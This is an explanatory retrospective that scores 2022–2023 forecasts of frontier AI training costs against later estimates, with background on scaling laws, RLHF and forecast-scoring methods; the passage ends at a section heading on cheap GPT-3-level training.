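# How 2022–2023 predictions about AI training costs, data, human feedback and open-weight models turned out

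## What was predicted in 2022 and 2023, and how can it be scored?

Large language models are programs that produce text after learning from enormous amounts of it. OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger one, GPT-4, in March 2023. Between those releases, Meta gave researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and within about a week someone leaked the complete model online. People began to argue publicly about questions that had mostly occupied specialists: what it costs to train such a model, whether enough text exists to train the next one, how far human feedback can steer these models, and whether a few companies can keep the technology to themselves. Researchers, executives and commentators answered with predictions, many of them confident.

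The predictions fall into four groups. On cost, some forecasters expected the largest training efforts to reach billions of dollars within a few years, while others expected a capable model to become cheap to build. On data, researchers projected that developers would run out of good human-written text, perhaps as early as the mid-2020s. On human feedback, critics argued that this training technique, which gave ChatGPT its helpful manner, would fail once models became too capable for people to judge. On open models, enthusiasts argued, in a leaked Google memo and elsewhere, that freely downloadable models would soon catch up with those that companies kept private.

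### How a language model is made

A model's parameters are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers. In pre-training, the first stage, the model reads a passage and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats for billions or trillions of tokens. The loss measures how far off the predictions are on average, and engineers try to get it as low as their budget allows.

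After pre-training, a language model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, and it may well follow a question with five more questions. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model behaves and reasons. They usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. ChatGPT's developers then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons to score answers as people would, because nobody can read millions of answers. The language model then produces many answers, and training pushes it towards the kind that score well. Where a program can check an answer, for example by running a piece of code, developers can use that check as the score instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

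RLHF was less widely used in 2023 than its fame suggests. In an autumn review of the year's AI research, Raschka (2023) named only InstructGPT (ChatGPT's predecessor), ChatGPT and Llama 2 as prominent models that used it. Most open projects skipped it because it was too tricky to implement.

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the final run is the one that produces the released version. A run's size is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In the usual kind of language model, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Total computation is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens.

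Converting operations into dollars requires a price for computer time. Willison (2023), in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, did this for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that took 14 days to train on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. That is about 32,000 chip-hours, or about $35,000 at the rental prices of the time. This is the final-run cost, whereas the development cost would also include experiments, failed runs, data and staff. For a large model, the two can differ so much that a forecast may be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

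An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's computers, and customers send it requests. Developers that release weights may still withhold other details. Raschka pointed out that Meta described the training data of its first Llama model but kept that of Llama 2 private. OpenAI had published the design of its earlier models but kept GPT-4's secret. This secrecy makes forecasts harder to score, because the outcome used to check a prediction about cost is often itself an outsider's estimate.

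### The Chinchilla rule

A fixed computing budget fixes the product of model size and amount of training text, so a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in computation into size, so that ten times the computation would go to a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times the text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

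Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computation. They also fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted an equation to the results:

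loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of language that no model can remove, the middle term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the last is the penalty for too little text. The model size that minimises the loss for a given amount of computation, 6ND, is proportional to that computation raised to the power β/(α+β). If the two penalties shrink at about the same rate, that power is about one half. The three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with the 0.73 implied by the older advice. When model size doubles, the amount of training text should therefore double too.

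The test was a model called Chinchilla, which used the same computation as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the training text (1.4 trillion tokens). It did better than Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Under this rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of computation, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires ten times as much text. By the main estimate of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Anyone who trusted the rule and expected training budgets to keep growing therefore had to expect a large increase in demand for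 text. As a result, predictions about data from these years often depend on a prediction about spending.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the fitted equation was faulty. The fitting program had stopped too early, and its results implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The corrected fit gave about 20. But the best ratio depends on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) put it at 10 to 12, with no clear drift as computation grew. The rule that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion seems more reliable than the figure of 20.

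Developers also had good reason to depart from the rule, which minimises loss for a given amount of *training* computation but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text than the rule recommends, and *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3 models as using about ten times the recommended amount. Hoffmann and colleagues never showed their models the same text twice, so their results did not show whether a developer short of fresh text could repeat old text instead. Anyone who used the rule to forecast when data would run out had to make an assumption about repetition.

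### From a claim to a verdict

Scoring starts from the forecaster's own words and their date. A forecaster might have written in 2023, "Training a top model will cost a billion dollars by 2026, because larger models are always better, so only three companies will survive." This invented claim has three parts: an event (the billion-dollar run), a mechanism (the advantage of larger models) and a consequence (the shrinking of the industry). Any of these can be right without the others. For example, the cost might reach a billion dollars because chips became scarce, and a dozen companies might pay it. A single score would hide where the reasoning failed, which is the most useful thing to learn from the claim.

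The scorer then decides what would make the claim true, and by when, reading the words in their ordinary sense at the time. "Cost" needs particular care, for the reason given above. There are five possible verdicts. *Right* means that the event happened on time and at about the stated size. For a single number, within a factor of two is a reasonable standard, because estimates of the outcomes are rough. *Partly right* means that the event came late or in a weaker form, or that only some parts of a compound claim came true. *Wrong* means that the deadline passed and the event still has not happened. *Not yet due* means that the deadline is after December 2026. *Too vague to score* means that two informed people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the claim came true. A claim that something will happen "soon" can still be scored. If something was predicted in 2023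 as imminent and has not happened by the end of 2026, the prediction is wrong in any normal sense of the word.

For example, Willison recalled thinking in January 2023 that "it would be years before I could run a useful LLM" (large language model) on a personal computer. The mechanism behind this prediction was hardware, since Willison expected to need a server costing over $10,000 even with the model's parameters in hand. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released code that ran Llama on a MacBook. Whether that first version was useful is debatable, but by December Willison was running a model on a phone and calling it surprisingly great. The predicted event and the mechanism were both wrong. This evidence is weaker than a dated statement from January would be, because Willison wrote the expectation down eleven months later, when the answer was known.

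Five-step scales have been used before, but the scores depended partly on who did the grading. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999 about the year 2009, from "true" through "cannot decide" to "false". Nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true, while a second group, recruited through another website, rated 30 per cent that way. Both groups found slightly more than a tenth impossible to decide. Kurzweil himself, using a different list, counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a published list behind the 86 per cent claim and found 7 per cent correct.

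Much of that spread comes from interpretation, but scores also depend on how finely the scorer divides the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would remain conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second true, then wondered whether the second deserved any credit. It surely deserves very little. Another commenter noted that a forecaster could issue a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and all would be right or wrong together. Several 2023 claims that rest on the same premise are likewise closer to one success or failure than to several, which is a good reason to distrust overall percentages.

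### Log error and the Brier score

Calling a forecast "wrong" doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild one. For quantities, log error measures the size of the miss. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, so an exact forecast scores 0, one ten times too high scores +1, and one ten times too low scores −1. Suppose a training run costs $250 million. A forecast of $1 billion is four times too high and scores log₁₀(4), or about +0.6, while a forecast of $62.5 million is four times too low and scores about −0.6. Measured in dollars, the first miss would look four times as bad as the second. Log error is more suitable here because forecasts about fast-growing quantities go wrong by multiples.

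Small mistakes about growth also compound. If a forecaster expects a cost to quadruple every year and it actually triples, the forecast will be 4.2 times too high after five years, a log error of +0.62. After one year, the log error would be only +0.12. A fair comparison of log errors therefore has to account for how far ahead each forecaster was predicting.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If someone gives an 80 per cent chance that a company will release a certain model by June, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company does so and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

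The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent. Announcing 100 per cent gives an expected score of 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, where lower is better. Announcing 70 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no other announcement does better, so the forecaster's best option is to report the probability they believe. Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so ran from 0 to 2. On the halved scale now in common use, the ten rain forecasts in Brier's worked example scored about 0.10. It rained on 30 per cent of those days, and forecasting 30 per cent every day would have scored 0.21.

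A Brier score for one prediction is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a good forecaster who says 80 per cent should still be wrong one time in five. Calculating the score also requires a probability from the forecaster, which bold predictions in interviews rarely include. A scorer who added one afterwards would be choosing the score.

### Selection, retelling and hindsight

The claims people still remember from 2022 and 2023 are not a random sample of what forecasters believed. A prediction becomes famous because its author was prominent, because it was alarming, or because it later looked brilliant or foolish. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) describes a commissioned study that tried to avoid this bias by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, and scoring only their non-fiction predictions. Asimov got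 about half right and Heinlein about 35 per cent. The article found no clear benchmark for a good rate, because so much depends on the difficulty of the predictions, which the study graded from "already generally known" to "prescient". Luu instead began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found that all of them did poorly, and added better forecasters from memory for contrast, which Luu admitted brought the bias back in.

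No such clean sample exists for the AI claims, so it is more sensible to compare people who answered the same question at about the same time than to calculate a general hit rate. Forecasting tournaments help because their organisers fixed the questions in advance.

Retelling can make a prediction seem more or less accurate than it was. Luu went back to an interview with the designer Buckminster Fuller, whom some people credit with predicting Bitcoin, and found him describing a future "realistic accounting system" for wealth, based on energy. Bitcoin does not come close to matching that system's properties. Conditions are the easiest part of a prediction to lose. A headline writer can shorten "If present trends continue, the stock of text could run out by 2026" to "AI will run out of data in 2026", and the researcher then gets blamed for a claim they never made. Where the original survives,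 it takes precedence over any press account.

The last difficulty is that the scorer knows how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He also told some students which outcome had occurred, often falsely. One group not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while students told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had occurred, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after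 "sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it rather irrelevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore open to doubt, but scorers can easily guard against it by relying on evidence available when the forecaster spoke and checking what rival forecasters were saying that month.

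A related bias affects how people rate the quality of a judgement more than how likely they think it was to succeed. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate medical decisions. Participants rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. People can make the same error when they score forecasts. A forecaster may name the right year for a bad reason, or reason well and be wrong because of an event that no one had grounds to expect. The mechanism behind a forecast therefore needs its own evidence, even when the event has already been scored "right".

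## Did the largest training runs cost as much as forecast?

In late 2022, prominent forecasts of what the largest training run would cost two or three years later ranged from $35 million to $1 billion. By August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release, the top of the range had risen to $10 billion. Forecasters may have disagreed partly because they defined cost differently. Estimates of GPT-4's training cost alone range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what the estimator counts.

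### What forecasters expected

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that growth in training costs was about to become unaffordable. It took a trend that OpenAI researchers had identified in 2018, in which the computation used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year, and priced it at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. A model on that trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. It would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American research project, by October 2022, and as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. By June 2026, the cost would have exceeded the annual GDP of the United States.

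Cheaper chips barely changed this result. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the trend line would cross US output in November 2026 instead of June, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break "within two to three years at the latest", and thought it might have broken already, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend line predicted. They also pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making thousands of processors work on one model. They expected the largest runs to keep growing, but more slowly, with AI progress coming more from better algorithms and specific applications.

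In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it approached 1 per cent of the output of the largest national economy. The forecast was part of an estimate of when companies could afford the computation for AI that transforms the economy. Cotra based it on how much a company would be willing to pay for such AI and what fraction of a project's budget would go to the final run. Cotra also thought the costliest run would probably be one that its developer had not released, and that it might cost two to eight times as much as the public ones. In 2022 Cotra became less confident that a run would cost $1 billion by 2025, even while moving the expected date of transformative AI earlier, from 2050 to 2040.

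A forecasting tournament put almost the same question to superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They had until the end of October 2022 to forecast how much the largest AI experiment would spend on computing by the end of 2024, and their median answer was $35 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) compares this forecast and the reasoning behind it with Cotra's. Many of the superforecasters had estimated what the largest runs cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which would take it from $35 million to about $300 million.

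In January 2023, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, published *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems released since 2009. Costs had roughly tripled every year across all the systems, but had grown only about 1.6 times a year among the largest ones since 2015. The most expensive was Google's mathematics model Minerva, at an estimated $3.3 million. The analyst doubted these estimates and adjusted them, partly by intuition, to reach a best guess of $380 million for the most expensive run in 2025, with a 90 per cent range from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

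Company leaders began to give their own figures in the spring of 2023. In April TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected models to keep growing, and in August he described a path on which the largest would cost $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025. That autumn the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion to train a single model within a year.

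### How to estimate what a run cost

Developers rarely publish the bill for a training run, so outsiders calculate it:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed here means the advertised maximum number of operations a chip can perform per hour, and utilisation is the fraction of that maximum it achieves in practice.

GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI published its size. By the usual rule, training it took 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Lohn and Musser measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second, and GPT-3 needed about 3,640 of them. One of Google's TPU v3 units, running at its advertised maximum, would take 57 hours to do one petaFLOPS-day, so the whole run would take about 207,000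 hours of machine time. At just under $8 an hour, that would cost $1.65 million.

No large run reaches the processors' advertised maximum speed, because they sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or from other processors. Epoch AI assumed 35 per cent utilisation in its 2023 analysis. At that rate, training GPT-3 takes almost three times as many hours as at full speed and costs about $4.7 million. Lohn and Musser had deliberately chosen low figures and thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the actual cost.

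The inputs for GPT-4 are uncertain because OpenAI kept the design secret. Outsiders commonly estimate that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can perform 312 trillion a second. At 35 per cent utilisation, that is about 51 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour cost $1.50, the run cost $76 million. Figures of about $80 million come from this calculation, and an error in any of the four inputs changes the result in proportion.

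But a rental price includes the chip owner's profit, and large developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private rates. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) preferred to count the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity, which they called the amortised cost. On their assumptions, AI hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better chips appear, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8 per cent of the hardware's starting value. They estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and 8 per cent of that is $64 million. Their estimate for the run was lower, at $40 million, because the A100 had been on sale since 2020 and the chips had already lost much of their value before training began. This was about half the figure based on rental prices.

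When asked in April 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million, Altman said it had cost more. He did not say what the figure covered, but it fits the development cost well. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run. Counting the whole project raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost in the four models they examined.

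GPT-4's cost can reasonably be put at $40 million, $80 million, "more than $100 million" or $800 million, depending on whether the figure measures depreciation, rental, development or purchase. A forecast of $100 million for the largest run of 2023 could therefore look accurate or eight times too low for the same run.

### What the largest runs cost

Cottier and colleagues measured the trend across 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it was released. The amortised cost of the models' final training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high for individual runs but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5. The choice of method therefore affects forecasts of dollar amounts much more than forecasts of growth. If amortised costs continued on this trend from GPT-4's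 $40 million, a run would cost $1 billion at about the start of 2027.

The next large increase after GPT-4 was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The usual estimate for its final training run is about $400 million. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs for all its released models, including GPT-4.5. If that total is roughly correct, GPT-4.5's final run cost less than $1 billion.

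Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost slightly more to train. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, the cost comes to $490 million. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, also gave $490 million. Both calculations start from the same 246 million hours, so they would share any error in that estimate. It depends on vague public statements by xAI and on an assumption about how much larger the run was than Grok 3's.

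The choice of costing method affects comparisons between runs from different years. GPT-4's cost was twice as high by rental price as by depreciation, while the two methods give matching costs for Grok 4. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost therefore rose about twelvefold by depreciation and sixfold by rental price. Over the 28 months between the two releases, that is growth of 2.9 and 2.2 times a year, respectively. The estimate from the earlier data, 2.4 times a year, falls between them.

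After that, the record cost seems to have stopped rising for a while. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, using Epoch AI's database and adjusting for inflation. In July 2026 the figure was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's. On the trend of 2.4 times a year, it should have reached about $740 million by then. In an undated summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the summary may not cover the newest models.

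One reason for the pause was OpenAI's decision to pre-train GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and put more effort into later stages of training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each major GPT model before GPT-5 had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the last. A GPT-5 that followed this pattern would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, that would have cost about $980 million, so GPT-5 might have been the first billion-dollar run. But many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

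### Has any single run cost $1 billion?

As of early December 2026, no public estimate puts a final run above $1 billion. The highest well-documented figure is about half that.

A developer could easily have spent more than $1 billion on a training run without outsiders knowing. Epoch AI's database includes cost estimates for only some models, and estimates for new ones arrive late. Grok 5 is an obvious candidate. SpaceX, which now develops Grok, said in a stock-market filing in May that the model was in training at its Colossus II data centre in Memphis (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, by August that site had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips and had cost $35.8 billion to build. At $2 per H100-hour, a run using the whole site would cost $1 billion in less than three weeks. SpaceX shares the site with other companies, but a run using a quarter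 of it would reach $1 billion in about eleven weeks, a fairly ordinary length for a training run.

Money is no longer much of an obstacle either. The same SpaceX filing disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a billion-dollar run would take 2 per cent of that. Later estimates may well show that one of 2026's models cost at least $1 billion to train, but a forecast that named 2024 or 2025 would still have been early.

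### Scoring the dollar forecasts

The table compares each forecast with the final-run cost of the largest known run. For 2024, that run is GPT-4.5, at $400 million. OpenAI released it in February 2025, but the tournament's rules counted unreleased models. For 2025, the largest known run is Grok 4, at $490 million.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Log error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | $35 million in 2024 | $400 million | −1.1 | Wrong |
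| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion in 2025 | $490 million | +0.3 | Partly right |
| Epoch AI (January 2023) | $380 million in 2025 | $490 million | −0.1 | Right |
| Amodei (August 2023) | $1 billion in 2024 | $400 million | +0.4 | Partly right |
| Amodei (August 2023) | $10 billion in 2025 | $490 million | +1.3 | Wrong |
| *State of AI Report* (2023) | Over $1 billion within a year | $400 million | at least +0.4 | Wrong |

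Amodei's figure for 2024 and the *State of AI Report* prediction are almost the same number, but they get different verdicts because the report set a threshold and Amodei gave a rough estimate. Nobody is known to have crossed the threshold in time, while the largest run cost enough to meet a looser version of Amodei's estimate.

The superforecasters' prediction for the end of 2024 was too low by a factor of eleven, and it was already too low before they submitted it. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and even the lowest estimate of its cost, $40 million, is more than they predicted. They could not have known this, but they could have allowed for unreleased models, which the question included. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar noted that the forecasters' written reasons never mentioned such models. Anyone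 who applies a modest multiplier to published costs is starting from figures that are a year or more out of date, which leads to a large underestimate when costs more than double every year. The superforecasters did even worse on the growth rate, and GPT-4.5 cost more than their median implied for 2050.

Cotra's forecast, made two years earlier, was much more accurate. Adjusting it from 2020 dollars for inflation raises its error from +0.3 to about +0.4, which makes it about two and a half times too high. An unreleased run larger than Grok 4, which Cotra had expected, would reduce the error. In 2022, Cotra became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, and this is hard to score. The change was right, since no such run is known, yet the original figure was still far closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' $35 million.

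Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's model, judged the model "pretty close" on willingness to spend and credited it with more or less predicting the data-centre boom. That verdict is fair for the mechanism, because companies did prove willing to spend enormous sums on the prospect of powerful AI. But a data centre trains many models and serves millions of customers, so the boom is not evidence that a single run reached the predicted size.

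Epoch AI's $380 million was the best of these forecasts, but it would have been far too low if the analyst had only extended past trends. Starting from Minerva's $3.3 million and tripling every year gives about $96 million for the middle of 2025, which is five times too low. The trend for the largest systems gave only $80 million for the beginning of 2030, and GPT-4.5 passed that five years early. The analyst corrected for known biases in the cost estimates and took account of the available evidence about future spending, which raised the forecast by about the right amount. Some luck was probably involved, since the top of the 90 per cent range was 27 times the bottom. Still, the analyst published that range, and the outcome fell near the middle of it.

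### Did the larger forecasts mean something else?

Amodei's forecast of $10 billion for 2025 was about twenty times too high. By coincidence, the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware was also twenty times the amortised cost of its final run. This suggests that one could defend the forecast by reading it as the cost of the computer cluster a developer has to buy, rather than the cost of one run on it.

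The starting points of Amodei's forecasts are evidence against this reading. *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (Shibu, 2024) reported that in July 2024 Amodei put the cost of training a model at about $100 million and said that models then in training cost "more like a billion". A hundred million dollars roughly matches GPT-4's rental or development cost, but it would have bought only an eighth of GPT-4's hardware. If Amodei had been counting clusters, the existing models would already have cost nearly a billion. His later wording also suggests that he meant individual runs. Marketing AI Institute summarised a long interview in which Amodei guessed that runs cost around $1 billion at the time and would rise to a few billion "per training run" the next year, with perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. He had moved the date for $10 billion back by a year but was still giving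 the cost of a training run.

The forecast of $1 billion for 2024 is defensible as the full cost of developing a model. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $400 million, Cottier and colleagues' multiplier of 1.2 to 4 puts the computing for the whole project at between $480 million and $1.6 billion, before staff. The $10 billion forecast is too high even when development costs are included. Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million by four gives about $2 billion, and if staff made up as much as half of the total, the project would have cost about $4 billion. Both assumptions are generous, and the result is still less than half the forecast.

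Amodei's $10 billion figure would have been a good forecast of a company's computing budget for 2025, but readers in August 2023 would have understood it as the cost of a single model. OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 was roughly triple its computing budget for 2025, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Besides final training runs, that budget covered running models for customers and research that never led to a release. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Amodei therefore appears to have correctly foreseen a huge rise in spending but overestimated how much of it would go into one run.

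Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). That is less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Amodei had given for the largest models of 2024. The forecast concerned the industry's most expensive run, so the lower figure doesn't refute it, but it shows that a company could compete near the front in early 2025 without a run of that size.

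Of the large figures, only the $1 billion in Anthropic's fundraising document was a budget. TechCrunch's report put the planned model's training at on the order of 10²⁵ operations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. The final run would therefore have cost tens of millions of dollars, and the rest of the $1 billion had to be for other things. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and finds that it has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion in 2024 and well over $1 billion in the 18 months after April 2023, so the claim was right as a spending plan. The promise of a model "ten times more capable" can't be scored because the report gave no measure of capability.

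The original statement of the plan was correct, but some people retold it as a forecast of a billion-dollar training run, which was incorrect. The distinction has become even more important as spending has grown. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure every three months, more than twenty times its total for all of 2023.

### Did growth slow down?

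The trend that Lohn and Musser examined broke well before 2026, as they had predicted. Their trend line put the largest run at just over one million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, and at elevenfold growth a year it would have reached about five billion by the middle of 2025. Grok 4, the largest known run, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days, which is almost a thousand times smaller than the trend implied.

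This prediction was fairly safe, since few people would have expected a training run to cost more than US output. Lohn and Musser did less well at predicting what would happen after the break. They expected a partial turn away from "more compute" as the dominant strategy. Epoch AI now estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that still multiplies it more than six-hundredfold in four years. Costs grew more slowly than computation because newer chips do more work per dollar, which helped developers continue the strategy for longer than the 2022 projections suggested. Grok 4 cost almost exactly the $450 million that Lohn and Musser had called large "but not unobtainable" three and a half years earlier.

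Altman's remark about giant models was partly right, but only just. If "giant" refers to the size of the training run, OpenAI contradicted the remark with GPT-4.5, which cost five to ten times as much to train as GPT-4. GPT-5 fits the remark much better, because OpenAI used a smaller pre-training run and improved the model by other means, but it came out more than two years after he spoke. Altman may instead have meant parameter counts, in which case outsiders can't check the claim properly because OpenAI stopped publishing them. The pause in record costs after Grok 4 is weak evidence that the era of giant models has ended, because SpaceX is training Grok 4's successor in a data centre that cost $35.8 billion.

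The longest-range forecasts cannot be checked yet. In 2023 Epoch AI predicted that a single run would cost 1 per cent of US output, about $233 billion at the time of the forecast, in 2040, with a 90 per cent range from 2033 to 2062. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of AI computing, warned the same year that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than the entire US economy produces. Heim was arguing that growth must slow, and told Fortune (2024) that before anyone spent even 1 per cent of output on a run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Grok 4 cost less than a four-hundredth of that 1 per cent. If costs multiplied by 2.4 each year, they would reach that level in about seven years. At the 1.6 times a year that Epoch AI assumed for the period after 2025, they would take about thirteen.

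## Did building a capable model become cheap?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at a cost of about $76 million in rented computing. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model of roughly the same standard for $5.6 million. Over the same period the largest known training run became about five times more expensive, at $400 million for GPT-4.5. Training therefore got cheaper only if the comparison holds the model's ability constant.

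Frontier cost is what a developer pays for the best model of the day. Fixed-capability cost is what it takes to match a stated level, such as GPT-4 as it stood in 2023. Fixed-capability cost falls because a dollar buys more computation each year and because better methods and data reduce the computation needed. Frontier developers get the same savings, but they use them to build a stronger model and spend more money as well, which is reasonable because a method that makes each training dollar more productive is also a reason to spend more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023 and that frontier training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, somewhat faster than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found in older data. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the fivefold yearly growth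 in computation.

People arguing about cost in 2022 and 2023 often had different quantities in mind.

### GPT-3 quality for under $500,000

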